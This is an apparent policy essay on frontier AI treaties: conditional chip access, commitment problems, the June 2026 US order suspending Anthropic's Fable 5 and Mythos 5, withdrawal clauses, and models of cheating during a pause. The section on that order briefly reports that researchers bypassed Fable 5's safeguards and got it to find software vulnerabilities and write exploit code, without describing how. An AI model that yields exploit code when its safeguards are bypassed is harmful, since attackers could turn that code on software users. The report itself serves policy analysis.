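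Chinese chips are a more direct threat to this leverage. Suppose outsiders could buy Chinese chips good enough to cut their loss from each party's restriction from 2 to 1. In the ten-state example, four parties would no longer be enough to bring in everyone else, because a state would join only after eight others had.

How close this is to happening depends on how many chips China can export after supplying its own developers. A shortage in China would leave few chips for other countries, at least for a time. But even a modest supply could undermine the threat against small countries, which need only a few thousand chips. Beijing could also offer chips to WAICO members for political reasons, without waiting for a surplus.

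### The case for conditional chips, and the replies

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would both make access to advanced chips depend on following safety rules. The main attraction is that a few suppliers could begin without a vote at the United Nations. A state that broke the rules after joining would lose access to the next generation of chips, which matters because chips soon become outdated. If the coalition applied the same rules to its own developers, its members would be asking others to accept limits they had accepted themselves.

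Critics could call this coercion. A government that signs because it would otherwise lose its data centres has not been persuaded that the rules are fair, and Pakistan has already warned that pacing AI could become gatekeeping. Barrett would accept penalties against states that benefit without contributing, but not against those with little stake in the problem. By that standard, a coalition could fairly withhold chips from a country that planned to host unregulated training runs, but would have a much weaker case for withholding them from a country that wanted a few thousand for translation and health care. Threatening either country would be fair only if the coalition also gave poorer states help with compliance and a say in the rules.

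Making access to chips conditional could also deepen the division into blocs. A chip coalition limited to American allies would look to Beijing like an extension of Pax Silica, the US initiative on AI supply chains. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that a failed attempt to link trade to cooperation could end in a trade war. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which the coalition's chipmakers and data centres need. Allowing any state, including China, to qualify under published standards would answer part of the objection, provided that an inspector outside American control decided who had complied.

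The hardest objection to answer is that every threat to withhold chips gives other governments a reason to make or buy them elsewhere, so using the leverage gradually destroys it. Supporters can point out that China has been building its own chip industry under the existing controls and would continue with or without a treaty. An offer of reliable access might weaken the commercial case for some Chinese factories. But a government that has lost its supply once will probably keep building its own as insurance, however good the offer.

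A chip coalition is therefore more likely to bring in middle-sized states than to bring in China, and it will become less effective as China exports more chips. If the United States and China first agreed to limit each other's developers, they could then apply the same conditions to American and Chinese chips. Outsiders would have no other major supplier, so the restriction would again put them at a disadvantage. This would also give Washington and Beijing joint control over who could build advanced AI, so other states would have good reason to insist on a say in the conditions before supplying either power with machines, minerals or data-centre sites.

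## Keeping the promises as technology and power change

States that sign a frontier AI treaty in return for benefits also have to believe that the benefits will keep coming. A state that stops its training programme gives up capability immediately, while the compute, model access or money it gets in return arrives over many years. In later years, the provider may have little reason to deliver. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can prevent a deal even when each side knows what the other would accept.

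### How a shift in power undermines a promise

In the earlier example, a treaty was worth 20, the leader expected 8 without it and the follower expected 4, so Nash's rule gave the leader 12 and the follower 8. Suppose the follower joins and closes its training programme. Five years later its engineers have left. If the treaty ended then, the follower would get nothing and the leader would get 14. If the leader then demands new terms, the surplus is 6 and Nash's rule gives the leader 17 and the follower 3. A follower that foresees this will refuse to join, because 3 is less than the 4 it can get by staying out. The leader may sincerely promise 8 today, but it can't stop a later government from reopening the deal.

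Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement ran into a version of this problem. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and removed most of its centrifuges, and in return other governments lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left anyway in 2018, under a new president, and restored its sanctions. Iran could respond by enriching uranium again, but a country that had let its AI researchers emigrate might find it harder to recover what it gave up.

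### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No treaty has yet promised access to a frontier model, but in June 2026 many countries learned how quickly such access could end. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general users and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

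Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

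The order was a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter required a licence for any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

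Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It was already in conflict with the administration, which had blacklisted it after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

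The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, while his order covered nearly all foreigners. US rules had also treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, and someone who sends a question to a model never receives its weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

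The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions.

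### How allied governments reacted

Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Two days after the US order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and don't diversify (Gillies and Ma 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could shut off infrastructure they controlled. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

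Governments also tried to get their access back. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They promised closer coordination in a joint statement at the end of the summit, but the scheme was still under discussion (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). The European Union held separate talks with the White House, as the order had cut off even the EU's own cybersecurity agency (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)).

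Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagreed in *The Anthropic episode* (2026), arguing that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since Lutnick's letter named China and Russia. But a state that depends on American models can still lose access over a dispute in which it has no part.

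In a second episode, in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them, and Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A treaty that relied on national institutes to test foreign models would be vulnerable to similar requests.

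The June shutdown did limited damage partly because Fable 5 was only three days old, and few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it. A similar order after five years of treaty-backed access would do much more harm, and it could affect users who don't know which model they are using. National Law Review (2026) warned companies to check for software that sent requests to the restricted models automatically.

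### Delivering in matched stages

The simplest protection is to exchange concessions a little at a time. In the earlier inspection example, the leading states pay 7 a year for inspections worth 10 to them. If they stop paying after receiving a year of inspections, they save 7 but lose their net gain of 3 in each remaining year. They should keep paying while at least three years remain. With two years left, they would save 7 and lose only 6 by stopping, so they have reason to default.

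Monthly payments reduce the leading states' temptation to default. These states would then save about 0.58 by skipping a payment but lose 0.25 for each remaining month, so they would be tempted only in the last two months. But if everyone knows the final date, the other states may stop inspections just before the expected default, which gives the leading states a reason to default even earlier. An agreement with no fixed end avoids this, though it may take longer to negotiate.

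Exchanging concessions in stages protects each side best when it can stop and take back most of what it has given. The United States and North Korea tried a staged exchange in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, whose key nuclear parts would arrive only after inspections. The oil often came late, the reactors fell years behind schedule, and the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. A state can easily divide inspections or chip deliveries into stages, but it would struggle to close a frontier laboratory gradually.

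### A reserve held by a third party

A provider can also hand over the benefit before anyone needs it. The IAEA owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of fuel for a large power reactor. The reserve has been ready for use since 2019. Donors contributed about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

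A country can buy from the reserve if a political dispute has interrupted its supply and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. It must have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force, have no unresolved question about its compliance before the agency's board, and pay the market price in advance. If it meets these conditions, its former supplier cannot veto the sale. Some developing countries were wary because they suspected that rich states would use the reserve to argue that nobody else needed to enrich uranium. No country drew on the reserve in its first years, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

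An AI version of a uranium reserve might hold chips and the weights of an approved model in a neutral country. If a supplier's government cut off a compliant party, the reserve's operator would run the model for that party's hospitals and public services. This would protect against a political cut-off much better than a promise would. However, the operator would have to replace the chips regularly, whereas uranium keeps for decades. Keeping 10,000 H100-class chips ready would cost roughly $127 million a year on the earlier estimate. The valuable weights would also give thieves a strong reason to attack the site.

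The supplier's government would have to approve the transfer of the weights in advance, and it would probably allow only an older model. Such a reserve would matter if a government cut off every American model at once, but it would have added little in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models were still running.

### Contracts, local hardware and arbitration

A contract with an AI company protects a state mainly against the company. It can fix prices, require notice before the company withdraws a model, and send disputes to arbitration. More than 170 states belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts disagreed after the June order about whether Europe should build its own AI or secure access through contracts and trade policy.

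No contract would have kept Fable 5 running for foreign users in June, because export controls override a company's promises. The treaty could instead guarantee compensation by requiring suppliers to deposit money with a neutral bank, which would pay the customer if service stopped for any reason. The customer could then buy a substitute, if another supplier existed and its government did not impose the same ban.

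Keeping hardware on the recipient's soil protects against losing the machines, but it does not guarantee continued access to AI. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, said in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting compute in France might give the country leverage in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off of American services. The recipient would also need the model weights, and chips that work without regular permission from the supplier. The supplier could then no longer stop the recipient from misusing them.

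Arbitration between governments can work against a powerful state if the winner has a way to retaliate. Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the World Trade Organization in 2002 and won the right to retaliate, including by suspending some protection for American intellectual property. The United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year for the benefit of Brazilian cotton farmers while the subsidies continued. An AI treaty could similarly let a state that loses promised access suspend patents or tax the supplier's companies.

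But Brazil waited eight years for its payments, whereas the June shutdown was over in less than three weeks. The trade system has also weakened. The United States blocked appointments to its appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. Washington also maintains that each state can judge for itself when national security justifies breaking a trade rule, and it gave national security as its reason for the June order. The United States would probably never consent to a treaty without a security exception, but a treaty that let the supplier decide when the exception applied would give other states no protection. A compromise would let the supplier suspend a service immediately but require it to provide an older model or pay compensation until arbitrators ruled.

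### Fixed terms and renegotiation

Safeguards of this kind enforce the original bargain, but the bargain may stop making sense. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have lived under it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they gain from a fixed term followed by renegotiation, because each state knows it can renegotiate if it does badly.

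Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise. States then learn little from experience, so new talks would be wasted effort. Her main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent, but countries such as Italy and West Germany did not know how it would affect their civilian nuclear industries. The final treaty had an initial term of 25 years.

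For AI the two parts of the argument conflict. Nobody knows who would gain most from a limit, which favours a short treaty term. But if a country's economy grew slowly under the treaty, its government would struggle to tell whether the treaty, a recession or poor electricity supply was responsible, which favours a longer one. The parties could reduce this noise by reviewing things they can measure directly, such as how much compute each state received, instead of the treaty's effect on growth.

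A fixed term also changes who has leverage. When the term ends, a state that has kept its inspectors, minerals or data-centre sites can threaten not to renew, but a state that has given up its only frontier programme has nothing left to withhold. The leader may then use the renegotiation to offer that state 3 instead of 8.

### Leaving the treaty

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight arms and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None included a condition, such as the danger passing, that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set how long the treaty would last and how a party could leave.

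| Agreement | Duration | Notice before leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made permanent | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many parties don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
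| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left, but parties have accused each other of cheating |
| Ozone convention, 1985 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Still in force |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Later US-Russian treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has given notice twice |
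| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

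Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal by imagining a state outside the treaty that buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so parties could leave in time to stay ahead. Of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau examined in 2010, about 28% had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

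The proposal is weakest at the end of the fifth year, because a government that wanted to resume racing would only have to reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed term to lapse could prepare for it in advance. Keeping the limit in force until the parties agreed to change it would be safer, although a leading state might then refuse to sign. Finke does not discuss benefit sharing, but the same choice arises there. If the payments end with the treaty, a state that can't rebuild its programme loses more than one that can.

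### Why cheating gets easier during a pause

Notice periods only help against states that announce their departure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a state that stays in the treaty and secretly resumes development. In its model, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind agree to a complete pause in making frontier models more capable.

If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating after one year could catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years could catch up in 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to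 discover cheating and respond.

Gan then asks when both countries would still choose the pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught in time gets the racing payoff of 1.0, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. If w is the number of months available for detection and m is the average number of detections per month that monitoring would produce, this requires

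m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. A pause raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so a country will accept m only up to 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can stay within this limit and still deter cheating only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

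| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A cheating leader also gains from growing compute | 12.4 |
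| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan's simulation suggested that it would cut the risk of catastrophe under a long pause by 32%, and the example applies that cut to an assumed risk of 10%. The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the model, not a predicted collapse. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends.

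These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The main example fixes the time available to detect a cheating leader at 12 months and assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a strategic defeat. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures scenario, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, which a defence ministry would probably find unacceptable.

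The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, the same inspections provide less protection each year. A treaty could tighten inspections on a schedule or limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

Gan does not include benefit sharing, but the formulas allow a rough test. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 at the end if both have kept to the pause. Cheating becomes less attractive to the follower, and the pause holds until about month 26, roughly seven months longer than without the payment. If the payment is 0.3, the leader gains too little from the pause to pay for the monitoring that would deter its own cheating, and the pause fails from the start.

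### What past treaties achieved

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security mostly did not.

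Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators control that showed potential to make those other treaties more effective. They also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes.

This does not settle how well a future AI treaty would work. States choose which treaties to join and when to accept enforcement, and they may accept it where they already intend to comply. Such studies also often compare members with non-members, which works poorly for a treaty that nearly every state has joined or one that changes how outsiders behave. The average effect across treaties can therefore be disappointing even though the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement, so there is little evidence of its benefits there.

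The difference between trade and security agreements still seems relevant. When a state breaks a trade agreement, the state it harmed can itself cut off access to a particular market. Suppliers of hosted compute could similarly deny service to states that break the safety limits. Recipients have no equally easy way to penalize a supplier that stops delivering, so deposits and a right to retaliate matter more to them.

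### How a benefit clause could adjust

A fixed amount of compute would soon become a small share of the total. If a developer's capacity doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, an allocation that began at 1% of that capacity would fall to about 0.03% after two and a half years. The chips would still be useful, and better methods would get more out of them, but the allocation would not help the recipient keep up with the leaders.

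Benefits promised as a percentage would keep up with growth, but a percentage of compute would eventually give recipients enough to train dangerous models. The growing part of the allocation should therefore be reserved for running approved models, while the limit on training stays the same for everyone. A percentage of revenue avoids that danger but, like a share of profits, pays little when developers' income falls.

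The treaty could combine a percentage with a minimum and a maximum. Suppose developers together pay 0.5% of their AI revenue each year, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $10 billion. They would pay $2.5 billion on revenue of $500 billion. If revenue fell to $200 billion, they would pay the minimum, and if it rose to $3 trillion, they would pay the maximum instead of $15 billion. A maximum might reassure a US Senate that has never approved the seabed treaty, even with its 1994 changes. Recipients could accept the maximum more easily if the parties reviewed it every five years and kept the existing terms until they agreed on new ones.

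Larger payments would also give providers more reason to default. A $2.5 billion deposit might discourage a provider from skipping a payment of the same size, but would do little to protect a $10 billion payment. The required deposit should therefore rise with the payments, so that a neutral bank always holds at least a year's worth. Even a deposit that large might not restrain a government whose companies had come to dominate the world economy. States would be wise not to close a programme they couldn't rebuild in exchange for payments due only after such a shift in power.
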